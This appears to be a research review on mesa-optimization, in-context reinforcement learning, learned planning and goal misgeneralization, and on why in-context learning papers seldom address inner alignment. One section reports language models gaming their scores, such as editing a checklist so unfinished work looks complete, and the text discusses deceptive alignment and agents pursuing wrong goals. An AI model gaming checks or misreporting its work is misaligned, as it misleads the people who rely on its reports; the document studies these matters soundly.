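In November 2016, two groups published almost the same idea. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*, 2016) and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*, 2016) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state (a list of numbers) from each step to the next. Each network received its observations, its previous action and the reward that followed. The weights stayed fixed during testing, so the network could store what it learned about a new task only in its hidden state.

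The simplest tasks were multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. Each arm gives a reward with its own hidden probability, and the player has a fixed number of pulls. Duan's group drew new probabilities for every game and trained the network to maximize its total reward over the whole game. No arm is best in every game, so the network has to try several, remember the rewards and settle on a good arm. The table compares its average total reward on new games with the results of random play and three hand-designed algorithms. One of these, the Gittins index, is theoretically optimal for a closely related problem.

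| Game | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network fell clearly behind only in the longest game with the most arms. The training method probably caused this, because the same network matched the Gittins index when the group trained it to copy that algorithm's choices.

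UCB1 is a useful comparison because it fits the wording of the 2019 definition surprisingly well. Before each pull, it gives every arm *i* a score,

$$\hat\mu_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{T_i}}$$

and pulls the arm with the highest one. Here μ̂ᵢ is the arm's average reward so far, *T*ᵢ is the number of times the algorithm has pulled it, *t* is the current step and *c* sets how much to explore. Suppose *c* is 1, and one arm has paid 60% of the time over 80 pulls while another has paid 50% of the time over 20 pulls. Their scores are about 0.94 and 1.18, so UCB1 pulls the second arm, which it knows less about.

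UCB1 searches a very small set of options for the one that scores highest on an explicit objective. That objective differs from reward. On the last pull of a game, new information is worthless, but UCB1 can still choose the arm with the worse record. If training had produced a network that runs UCB1, the network would be a mesa-optimizer with a slightly wrong objective. But we can't tell from total reward whether the network computes scores like these or follows another rule that explores about as well.

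The same method also worked in mazes that the network received as images. The maze and its target stayed fixed for two episodes. In small mazes, the average successful path fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second. In mazes larger than any in training, it fell from 180 to 152. However, the network occasionally forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

### A learned algorithm unlike the one that trained it

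Wang's group wanted to show that the learned algorithm can differ greatly from the algorithm used to train the weights. In one of their tasks, nine of the eleven arms paid 1 and a hidden target arm paid 5. The last arm, the informative one, paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm was the target. Each game lasted five pulls. A player who pulls the informative arm first earns 0.55 on average, then 5 on each of the other four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. A player who ignores it and tries the other arms until the target turns up averages only 11. The trained network learned to pull the informative arm once and then go straight to the target.

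The network therefore gave up reward in the short term to get more later. This need not involve planning, because the informative arm was in the same position in every game. Training could have stored a short fixed rule, "pull arm 11 first, then the arm it indicates", without the network computing the value of the information.

Wang and colleagues trained other networks on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities always added up to 1, so evidence about one arm was also evidence about the other. These networks did well on such pairs, but on independent arms they did worse than networks trained on independent arms. For example, if one arm pays 40% of the time, a network that relies on the old pattern should expect the other to pay 60%, when it may pay only 20%. This resembles the mismatches in regression models. The network may still be pursuing reward, but with a mistaken assumption about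 how the arms are related, so its poor results aren't good evidence of a wrong objective.

The most suggestive result came from the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish habit from planning. The first of two actions leads to state A 75% of the time and to state B otherwise, and the second action does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better state changes from game to game. If a player chooses the second action, unexpectedly lands in A and gets a reward, a player acting from habit would repeat that action. A player who knows how the task works would switch to the first action, because it usually leads to A. The network switched, even though the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained it was model-free, meaning that it never predicted the results of actions.

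Wang's group warned that this behaviour has other explanations. Because the transition probabilities never changed, the network could have stored the rule "if A seems to be giving reward, take the first action". It would then behave exactly like a planner even though it never looked ahead.

### The dispute over Botvinick's account

One of Wang's co-authors was Matt Botvinick, later director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Wang and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the brain's prefrontal cortex resembles one of these recurrent networks. Botvinick discussed the work in an interview, which Adam Scholl summarised in a 2020 LessWrong post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. According to Scholl, the researchers hadn't set out to build a second learning algorithm, were surprised to find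 one, and concluded that one will appear whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and its tasks are related. Scholl called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and wrote that he felt alarmed.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". When an agent can't see everything that matters, the best policy depends on what it has observed so far, and in a bandit game that means learning which arm gives the most reward. Shah accepted that one could describe the network as having acquired a learning algorithm, but he objected to treating this as important new evidence, because anyone who worked out the best policy for the task would have predicted it. Another commenter added that the results weren't really evidence about mesa-optimization, because they showed nothing about the networks' internal structure.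 Scholl later edited his post to note that Shah and Evan Hubinger disagreed with him.

Commenters also disagreed about how sophisticated the learned algorithm was. One suggested that a very simple heuristic might be enough, such as usually choosing whatever had recently given the most reward. Another replied that researchers in this field generally argue that the hidden state tracks the statistics an ideal Bayesian player would need. In a bandit game, these are the numbers of wins and losses for each arm. If all win probabilities were equally likely at the start, an arm with three wins and one loss has an estimated chance of winning of 4/6, and one more loss only lowers this to 4/7. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) supports this view conditionally, describing the trained network as approximating the Bayes-optimal policy if the network is expressive enough and training finds the global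 optimum.

Shah's argument is a good reason not to be surprised by the result, but the result still matters for safety. If capable agents have to learn while they act, learned learning algorithms will be common, and their properties will matter whether or not anyone predicted them. The point about internal structure is harder to answer, because a network that keeps count of wins and losses is learning but need not search through anything.

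Scholl also saw a reason to doubt his own alarm. If brains contain mesa-optimizers, they don't regularly cause catastrophic inner alignment failures in people. One reply was that such a failure might not look like a malfunction, because a part of the brain with its own goals would still do many sensible things. The failure might show up only as people pursuing a wider range of goals than their genes can account for.

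### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers to learn from reward without training them to maximize it. They first ran standard reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and saved each agent's learning history, from its poor early attempts to near-perfect play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these histories from the preceding observations, actions and rewards. Because the agents improve over time, the transformer has to choose slightly better actions than those it has just seen to predict accurately.

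One of the tasks, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent knows its position and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. After each 20-step episode, the agent returns to the centre and the goal stays in place. The transformer was trained on 2,000 histories from this task. In tests with new goals, it explored until it found the goal and went back there in later episodes, without any change to its weights. A second transformer, trained only on expert behaviour, mostly failed to learn. Signs of learning appeared only once the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes.

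The transformer also learned faster than the algorithm it was imitating, partly because of how the group prepared the data. In one experiment, they kept only every tenth episode of a history, so the transformer had to predict, from one episode to the next, an improvement that had taken the original agent ten episodes.

Many readers took this as evidence that the transformer had learned a general reinforcement learning algorithm. Sam Marks thought so at first, but argued against it in the LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*. Dark Room has only 81 possible tasks, one for each square, and they are nearly identical. A transformer can do well on all of them with a simple rule: return to where an earlier episode ended in a reward, or wander if none did. Marks suspected that the transformer had learned roughly this, along with a tendency to act incompetently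 when the recent history looked like a beginner's. The rule also explains why imitating experts failed, because experts always reach the goal and so their histories contain no examples of what to do after missing it.

Because the transformer tends to match the level of play in its context, it may only be imitating the course of improvement. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer can learn the location of a new goal only from reward, and it must use that reward to find its way back. But remembering a rewarded place is a much narrower ability than reinforcement learning in general. Marks said he would change his mind if a transformer trained only on Dark Room learned, in context, a task such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

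Laskin's harder tasks don't meet this standard. One has an invisible key as well as an invisible door, which gives 6,561 combinations of locations, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer performed almost optimally on the rest, but it could have done so by remembering two locations instead of one.

In the bandit experiment, the rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms during training and mostly on even-numbered arms in the test. The transformer, which had learned from histories of the UCB algorithm, still did nearly as well as UCB, while networks trained with the RL² method did worse. This is probably because UCB makes no assumption about which arms give rewards, whereas training directly on reward encourages a network to favour the odd ones. The transformer had copied a somewhat general method, although the rule "stay with whichever arm is rewarded" would also work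 on the even arms.

Later work keeps the approach but addresses its weaknesses. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that such transformers tend to reproduce the inefficiencies of the algorithms they imitate, and adds a model of the environment that the transformer learns in context. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) focuses on complex tasks where the agent needs information from much earlier in its history.

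*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing what Marks doubted. It describes transformers trained to imitate three algorithms: UCB, a Bayesian planner, and Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action. Researchers can calculate these algorithms' internal states exactly, so the tests could cover the states and updates as well as the choice of actions. The trained transformers did much better than random ones on every measure. Over longer runs, those trained on UCB and the Bayesian planner held up better than the one trained on Q-learning. A random transformer is easy to beat, though, and these networks learned by copying a known algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show what a network would learn from reward alone.

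### Language models that learn from a score

Language models can also use reward in their prompts. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) gave models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters classification tasks, with rewards for their answers instead of labelled examples. The models improved, even when the label names were abstract and gave no clue to the categories. But the process was unstable until the researchers modified it, and the models were poor at learning from their mistakes, which requires reasoning about which answers remain.

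In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Song and colleagues used a similar loop for open-ended tasks. After each attempt, the model received a numerical score, and its next prompt included the earlier attempts and their scores. Its answers generally improved from round to round.

A model may improve its score in ways that nobody wanted, which is called specification gaming. McKee-Reid and colleagues studied this in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024). They let OpenAI models of that year, including GPT-4o, retry tasks after reflecting on their earlier attempts and the rewards they had earned. Some models began to game the tasks, for example by editing a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. The models' weights never changed, so feedback in the prompt was enough to bring out the behaviour.

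These cases are more worrying than a badly fitted line because the models acted on their surroundings to raise a score. But the wrong objective came from the experimenters, who rewarded something other than what they wanted. In the 2019 terms, that is closer to an outer alignment problem, set up inside the prompt. The results also don't show that the models run an internal process that maximizes reward. Human text contains many accounts of people who get a low score and try something cleverer, and a model trained on that text may be continuing the pattern. The three studies used models from 2025 or earlier and drew their conclusions from the models' behaviour.

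### Evidence of learned planning

The best evidence that training can produce internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play it using model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner. The network solved more levels when it had extra steps to compute before its first move, as one would expect from a direct optimizer in Beren Millidge's sense.

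*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) reproduced the result and found that the network sometimes walks in circles in difficult positions, which gives it extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the network's future actions from its hidden state. Using the probes to edit the hidden state changed the network's later actions accordingly.

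Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square of the board, their probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed a route that the network developed and revised as it computed. Writing a different route into the hidden state could make the agent follow it. The network's planning resembled a search that extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

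In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of this process to individual weights. Some of the network's channels represent movement in a particular direction, and small groups of weights extend a path from one square to the next. The strength of the activity in these channels works rather like an estimate of value and helps decide which of two competing paths survives. This is much closer to search than anything in the regression transformers, because the network builds alternatives, compares them and drops the weaker ones before it moves.

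The evidence for chess is weaker. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examined the network by itself. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the activity on the squares involved in that future move unusually impaired the network's choice of current move. The network therefore uses information about future moves, but it could represent one good continuation without comparing it with others.

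In all of these studies, the networks appeared to pursue the goal their designers intended, which was to solve the puzzle or win the game.

### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed the opposite combination in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and jumping over gaps. The agent did this much less often when the coin had been placed at random in a small share of the training levels.

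This is the red door example from 2019 in a real system, but it gives little evidence about whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer. The agent might represent the end of the level as a goal and work out how to get there. It might equally have learned a set of reactions, such as running right when the way is clear and jumping when there is a gap. Either would take it past the coin. An agent that only reacts has no objective in the 2019 sense, though an observer can summarise its behaviour as if it had one.

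An agent can represent a goal without searching. The LessWrong post *Selection vs Control* gives the example of a guided missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by a formula. It would then pursue an explicit objective without comparing alternatives, so it would have no goal in the sense used for mesa-optimizers.

None of the studies described here found learned search and a wrong objective in the same system. The Sokoban network searches, but for solutions its designers wanted. The CoinRun agent pursues the wrong goal, but nobody has shown that it uses search to reach that goal. The language models that gamed their scores were pursuing an objective the experimenters had supplied, and we don't know what internal process they used.

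## Why does this literature rarely discuss inner alignment?

The most likely reason is that researchers who study in-context learning want to know how a network learns from its input, and they choose what there is to learn in their experiments. This is an inference from what they wrote and cited.

### How five papers use the 2019 framework

Five of the papers discussed earlier show how little of the 2019 framework reached this research: the two from von Oswald's group, one each from Zheng's and Gatmiry's groups, and *Softmax ≥ Linear*, the classification study by Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025). The table shows how each paper refers to Hubinger and colleagues, and whether its introduction or closing discussion mentions safety or social impact.

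| Paper | Reference to Hubinger and colleagues | Safety | Social impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues (2022) | Source of the concept | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) | Source of the terminology, and a theory that the results complement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Zheng and colleagues (2024) | Source of the hypothesis | Not mentioned | No direct impact expected |
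| Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Dragutinović and colleagues (2025) | In an appendix on related work | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

This section is based on five papers, not a survey of the field. Two of the five have "mesa-optimization" in their titles, so the sample probably overstates how often researchers in this field cite the 2019 paper.

These papers also describe only part of the original idea. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues described the concept in one sentence as an optimizer that emerges within a learned network, then said they had found "one possible realization" of it. Zheng and colleagues call mesa-optimization a popular hypothesis that transformers learn some algorithms during training. Dragutinović and colleagues refer to "so-called mesa-learning", in which people interpret trained models as performing optimization when they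 run. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term because the inner objective might differ from the training objective. None of these descriptions mentions that possibility, so someone who knew the term only from these papers would have no reason to connect it with safety.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, a 2023 paper from von Oswald's group, keeps more of the framework. It writes down a mesa-objective and contrasts mesa-optimization with the base optimization, "over which we have explicit control". The contrast implies that experimenters have no such control over the inner process, which is the starting point of the safety worry. The paper presents its results as a complement to the 2019 theory, "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs", and calls for work outside its controlled setting. It doesn't discuss what would follow if the inner objective were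 the wrong one.

Gatmiry and colleagues describe the same hypothesis without using the term "mesa-optimizer" or citing the 2019 paper that introduced it. In their review of earlier work, they credit von Oswald's group with the idea that a transformer builds an internal loss for the task in its input and then optimizes that loss step by step, which is close to a definition of a mesa-optimizer.

### A different question

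Most of these researchers place their work in the study of meta-learning, which is much older than the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Von Oswald and colleagues, for example, cite ten references for a single sentence about learned learning algorithms, the earliest from 1987. These researchers could see why a network might learn to learn without drawing on AI safety, and Hubinger and colleagues gave them a convenient name for something their field had studied for decades.

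Dragutinović and colleagues set out to learn which learning algorithms transformers use in context. Gatmiry and colleagues set out to learn whether training can find the multi-step algorithms that earlier constructions had shown to be possible. Fully answering either question doesn't require considering whether a learned objective is good.

But the two subjects are closer than these aims suggest. Zheng's group wanted to know when mesa-optimizers emerge, which is one of the two main questions of the 2019 paper. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that a transformer first constructs a loss from the data in its input, then learns from the gradients of that loss. They studied the second step first and at greater length because they considered it more elaborate.

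The first part concerns where the inner objective comes from, so it is a mechanical version of the inner alignment question. Their evidence is the experiment in which an early layer learned to merge each *x* with its *y*. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) makes the connection explicit, stating that the mesa-objective is defined once the network has bound neighbouring tokens into pairs, and that optimization can then begin.

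In regression, choosing the objective is nearly a matter of formatting data, because the architecture and the task already favour squared error and only the pairing of inputs with targets is left to decide. An agent that acts in the world would have to settle much more, including which outcomes count as good. Regression tasks leave so little room for a surprising objective that researchers could study how an objective forms without noticing that their work bears on safety.

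### A harmless objective

Zheng and colleagues come closest to giving a reason. In a paragraph on limitations and social impact, they write that their work is mainly theoretical and that "we do not see a direct social impact of our theory". This is reasonable for a paper about how one linear attention layer fits a list of numbers, since a better fit would not harm anyone.

Another, more specific reason to find these networks harmless is that they lack something deceptive alignment requires. As Hubinger and colleagues described it, deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends across updates to the network's weights. A regression transformer fits *W* to one list and uses it only for that list. Nothing it computes carries over to the next list, so it has no objective that extends across weight updates.

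However, all these groups also present their work as a step towards understanding much larger models. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that in-context learning in language models emerges through mechanisms similar to the ones they found. If they were right, language models would have in-context objectives too, and the harmlessness of squared error on synthetic lists would be little evidence that those objectives are harmless. Zheng and colleagues open their abstract by crediting transformers with "a profound revolution to the world". This is consistent with their statement about social impact, because a theorem about a simplified model can have little direct effect however important the full model is. But the researchers use the relevance to large models to motivate their work, then leave it out when they consider the work's consequences.

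The harmless objective explains why nobody treats a regression transformer as dangerous, but not why the same papers don't discuss what their hypothesis would imply for a language model or an agent.

### Objectives that nobody can measure

A better explanation for the second omission is that researchers can't yet measure a large model's objective. In the regression experiments, they can write down a candidate objective, calculate its predictions and compare them with the network. Dragutinović and colleagues also found a way to read the two numbers that describe their softmax layer's learning rule from its trained weights. These numbers are the width of the similarity function and the constant that controls confidence. Nobody has a comparable method for language models, and researchers haven't even agreed on a list of candidate objectives for them.

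A careful researcher might therefore prefer to say nothing about alignment in large models. But that caution can't explain why so few researchers study misalignment in small models, where measurement is easy and they already have the tools. Gatmiry and colleagues, for example, proved a result that a safety researcher could have wanted for different reasons.

Their trained network makes *L* passes through one layer, and its preconditioning matrix suits the covariance of the training inputs. Suppose that new inputs have *r* times the training variance in some direction. Ignoring a small correction for the length of the lists, the error in that direction after *L* passes is the initial error multiplied by

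$$(1-r)^L$$

If *r* is 1.5, each pass halves the error and reverses its sign, so about 3% of it remains after five passes. If *r* is 2.5, each pass multiplies the size of the error by 1.5, so it is about 7.6 times as large after five passes. The error shrinks whenever *r* is between 0 and 2, and the theorem bounds the loss for inputs within that range.

Gatmiry and colleagues present this as a theorem about generalization outside the training distribution. In the 2019 paper's terms, it is a condition under which a learned optimizer keeps performing well on its training objective in unfamiliar situations. The theorem also shows that extra computation helps within a known range and does harm outside it. Their experiments cover the case where it helps. Networks trained with two or five passes kept improving when run for more, both on familiar inputs and on inputs with a different covariance.

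The field's vocabulary tends to obscure connections to inner alignment. Zheng and colleagues proved that their layer can learn gradient descent and still predict the wrong value, and they called this a limit on the mesa-optimizer's capability. That is probably the right description for a single layer, because one gradient step is a weak method. But if researchers describe every gap between training and behaviour as a problem of capability or generalization, they will have no reason to ask whether a network is competently pursuing a different objective.

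### Incentives and separate communities

Conference reviewers may also reward theorems and better performance more than remarks about safety. This is conjecture, but the papers contain some hints of it. Von Oswald and colleagues published their 2022 study at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and the future work they propose is mostly about better architectures and deeper understanding of larger models. Gatmiry and colleagues stress that theirs is the first convergence result for more than one layer. Reviewers' preferences could explain why both groups emphasise such contributions, but they might have done so anyway.

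The closing discussion in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. It discusses whether language models are "stochastic parrots", compares the learned optimizers to local learning rules in the brain, and ends with predictive processing, a family of theories in which intelligence rests on learned predictive models. This speculation goes well beyond the paper's theorems, and a paragraph on inner alignment would have been no more of a digression than the one on neuroscience.

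Some of these papers may not discuss inner alignment because the two communities don't read each other's work. The paper by Gatmiry's group fits this explanation, since it doesn't cite Hubinger and colleagues. The paper by Dragutinović and colleagues, which renames the concept, may fit it too. Later researchers may have taken the term "mesa-optimization" from von Oswald's group without much interest in where it came from.

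Von Oswald's group knew about inner alignment, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain why they wrote about other things. They cited the 2019 paper twice and explained its terms correctly. They also relied on Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads, which discusses the link between in-context learning and mesa-optimization as a safety concern. One co-author of the 2023 paper worked at Google DeepMind, which has its own alignment researchers.

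The best-supported of these explanations is that the two research communities study different questions. The lack of any way to measure objectives in large models best explains why researchers are cautious about discussing them. Lack of contact between the communities may explain why individual papers omit inner alignment. The incentives explanation has the least support, because the papers would read much the same without those incentives. Asking the researchers would provide better evidence than reading their papers.

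### Optimizers built into the architecture

Von Oswald's group did draw a practical conclusion from their findings, but it was about design. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a single attention layer could return the solution of a fully optimized regression loss. The mesa-layer of 2023 does this. From the keys *k*ᵢ and values *v*ᵢ seen so far, it computes

$$\hat\Phi = \arg\min_\Phi \; \frac12\sum_i \|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2$$

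and multiplies the result by the current query. The second term penalizes large weights, and training sets its strength through λ.

Solving this problem from scratch for every token would be slow, so the layer keeps a running matrix *R* that starts at λ times the identity. Each new key changes it by

$$R \leftarrow R - \frac{R\,k\,k^\top R}{1 + k^\top R\,k}$$

and the solution is the sum of the products *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ multiplied by *R*. In the earlier example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), suppose λ is 1. Then *R* goes from 1 to 1/2 after the first pair and to 1/6 after the second. The products sum to 10, so the fitted slope is 10/6 and the prediction for 3 is 5. A weaker penalty would bring it closer to 6.

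According to *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, the layer needs only two more matrix–vector products and two more products of vectors per token than standard attention. Its serious drawback was that it had to process tokens one after another, which makes training slow because modern hardware gains its speed by processing many tokens at once. The paper included only preliminary results on language.

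*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) removed much of this drawback. It processes the input in chunks and solves the least-squares problems with the conjugate gradient method, a fast iterative solver. In language models with about a billion parameters, it had a lower prediction loss than earlier recurrent designs but needed more computation to run.

Other groups arrived at related designs under the name of test-time training. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the hidden state of a recurrent network with the weights of a small model, which the network trains by gradient descent as it processes its input. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds momentum and gradual forgetting to this kind of memory. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea by treating a whole model and its training algorithm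 as nested optimization problems updated at different rates.

| Layer | What it does with new keys and values |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | Adds their products to a matrix, whatever the matrix already returns |
| Delta-rule layer | Takes one gradient step on the newest pair |
| Test-time-training layer | Takes gradient steps on a small model, which may be non-linear |
| Titans memory | Takes gradient steps with momentum, and gradually forgets |
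| Mesa-layer | Finds the best regularised linear fit to all pairs so far |

The optimization in a mesa-layer is written into its code, so we don't have to infer from probes and error curves whether the layer optimizes something. That question remained open for the trained transformers.

### What a built-in optimizer leaves to training

Hubinger and colleagues briefly considered such designs in 2019. They suggested that programmers could hard-code the optimization algorithm and let the learned part of the system provide only the objective. They reasoned that the more optimization programmers build in, the less a network gains by learning its own optimizer. They were thinking of explicit search, as in game-playing programs, but a least-squares solver follows the same pattern.

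The mesa-layer's success on simple tasks fits this reasoning, since the layer left little for a learned optimizer to add. But the network had only two layers, barely enough for a learned optimizer to form, so the experiment can't show whether a large network with built-in solvers would still learn further optimization around them.

Hard-coding the algorithm also doesn't determine what it is used for. Suppose each token contains three numbers, and the input has two tokens, (1, 2, 5) and (2, 4, 1). If the learned matrices use the first number as the key and the second as the value, the least-squares slope without a penalty is (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/5 = 2. If they use the third number as the value instead, the slope is (1 × 5 + 2 × 1)/5 = 1.4. The solver is correct in both cases and its code is the same, so someone who inspected only that code could not tell which number the matrices had selected as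 the value.

Sun and colleagues built this division of labour into their design. Their inner model learns to predict one learned view of each token from another, and ordinary training sets these views so that the whole network predicts text well. In effect, the base optimizer determines the mesa-objective. This is closer to the arrangement in the 2019 paper than most of the in-context learning experiments are, even though the designers supplied the inner algorithm.

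The learned layers before a solver also matter, because they determine which pairs it receives. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* reports that networks made entirely of mesa-layers generally did worse than the version with a softmax layer in front. In the few-shot test described earlier, that softmax layer should produce the same spurious pairs as in an ordinary transformer, and even a perfect solver would fit them.

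Building the optimizer into the architecture helps with inspection. "Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers" describes mesa-layers as potentially more interpretable than the chains of ordinary layers they replace. Researchers would know the exact form of the objective, a squared error between two vectors, but they would still have to work out its content, because keys and values deep inside a language model are long vectors whose meaning nobody knows.

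None of this makes the layers dangerous, because they predict values from keys without taking into account the effects of those predictions. An outer network could still use the predictions to choose actions, and inspecting the solver's code would not reveal the goal of those actions.

### Work that connects the two subjects

A few researchers have worked on both inner alignment and in-context learning. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, also led *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-Optimal Agents* (2020) with Delétang and colleagues. They trained recurrent networks that learn from experience while their weights stay fixed, and compared them with ideal Bayesian players on prediction and bandit tasks. The networks behaved very similarly to the ideal players, as theory had predicted.

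The group also compared the internal workings of the networks and the Bayesian players. They learned a map from the internal states of one system to those of the other, then checked whether the second system, started from a mapped state, would carry on as the first would have done. To a good approximation, it did. This partly answers the complaint, made about Botvinick's account of similar networks, that good behaviour reveals nothing about internal structure. The result shows that the networks keep track of roughly what a Bayesian player would, but not that they search through options, and the study compared them with players pursuing the goal the experimenters had set.

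More recent work connects in-context learning to inner alignment mostly by argument. The 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* treats the theory of in-context learning as a safety problem in its own right, and *Institutional AI* (2026) cites such research to support a worry about diverging objectives. Because the original papers don't state which safety conclusions their results support, readers have to decide for themselves, and they can easily move from "the network optimizes" to "the network optimizes for something else" without noticing that the second claim needs separate evidence.

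Safety researchers' experiments differ from in-context learning experiments more in their choice of training data than in their methods. An in-context learning researcher who wants a network to generalize will usually try to make the training data varied and unambiguous. The CoinRun experiment deliberately used a training set in which two goals led to the same behaviour, so that researchers could later separate the goals and see which one the agent had learned. Someone interested only in performance would see that ambiguity as a mistake to correct.

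Researchers also looked for plans inside the Sokoban network, which most research on in-context learning would not have called for, because regression involves no planning. The forum debates about retargetability and consequentialist objectives produced no data, but they helped clarify how many different things people can mean by "this network is an optimizer."

Researchers outside AI safety also find mismatched objectives. The clearest small example, the transformer that fits spurious pairs, came from von Oswald's group, who were trying to explain an odd error curve. Work on in-context learning is also more precise than the safety experiments, because researchers can work out almost everything a linear attention layer does from its weights, whereas nobody can say what, if anything, the CoinRun agent optimizes internally.

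The two approaches could be combined with little extra work. The softmax layers trained by Dragutinović and colleagues learned either to copy the labels of similar examples (selection) or to rule out the labels of distant ones (elimination). Both strategies work when a list contains equal numbers of examples from each of the five classes, as every training list did.

Now suppose an experimenter gives both networks, which were trained on the same task, a very easy question: a list in which every example has the same label. The network that selects should choose that label. If the other network subtracts the labels it attends to, it should do the opposite and rate that label below the four that never appear.

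This result alone wouldn't show that the networks have different objectives, because selection and elimination may be two methods of pursuing the same objective. To test for different objectives, researchers would need to choose training data that two objectives fit equally well, as in CoinRun, and then make the kind of comparison described earlier for regression.
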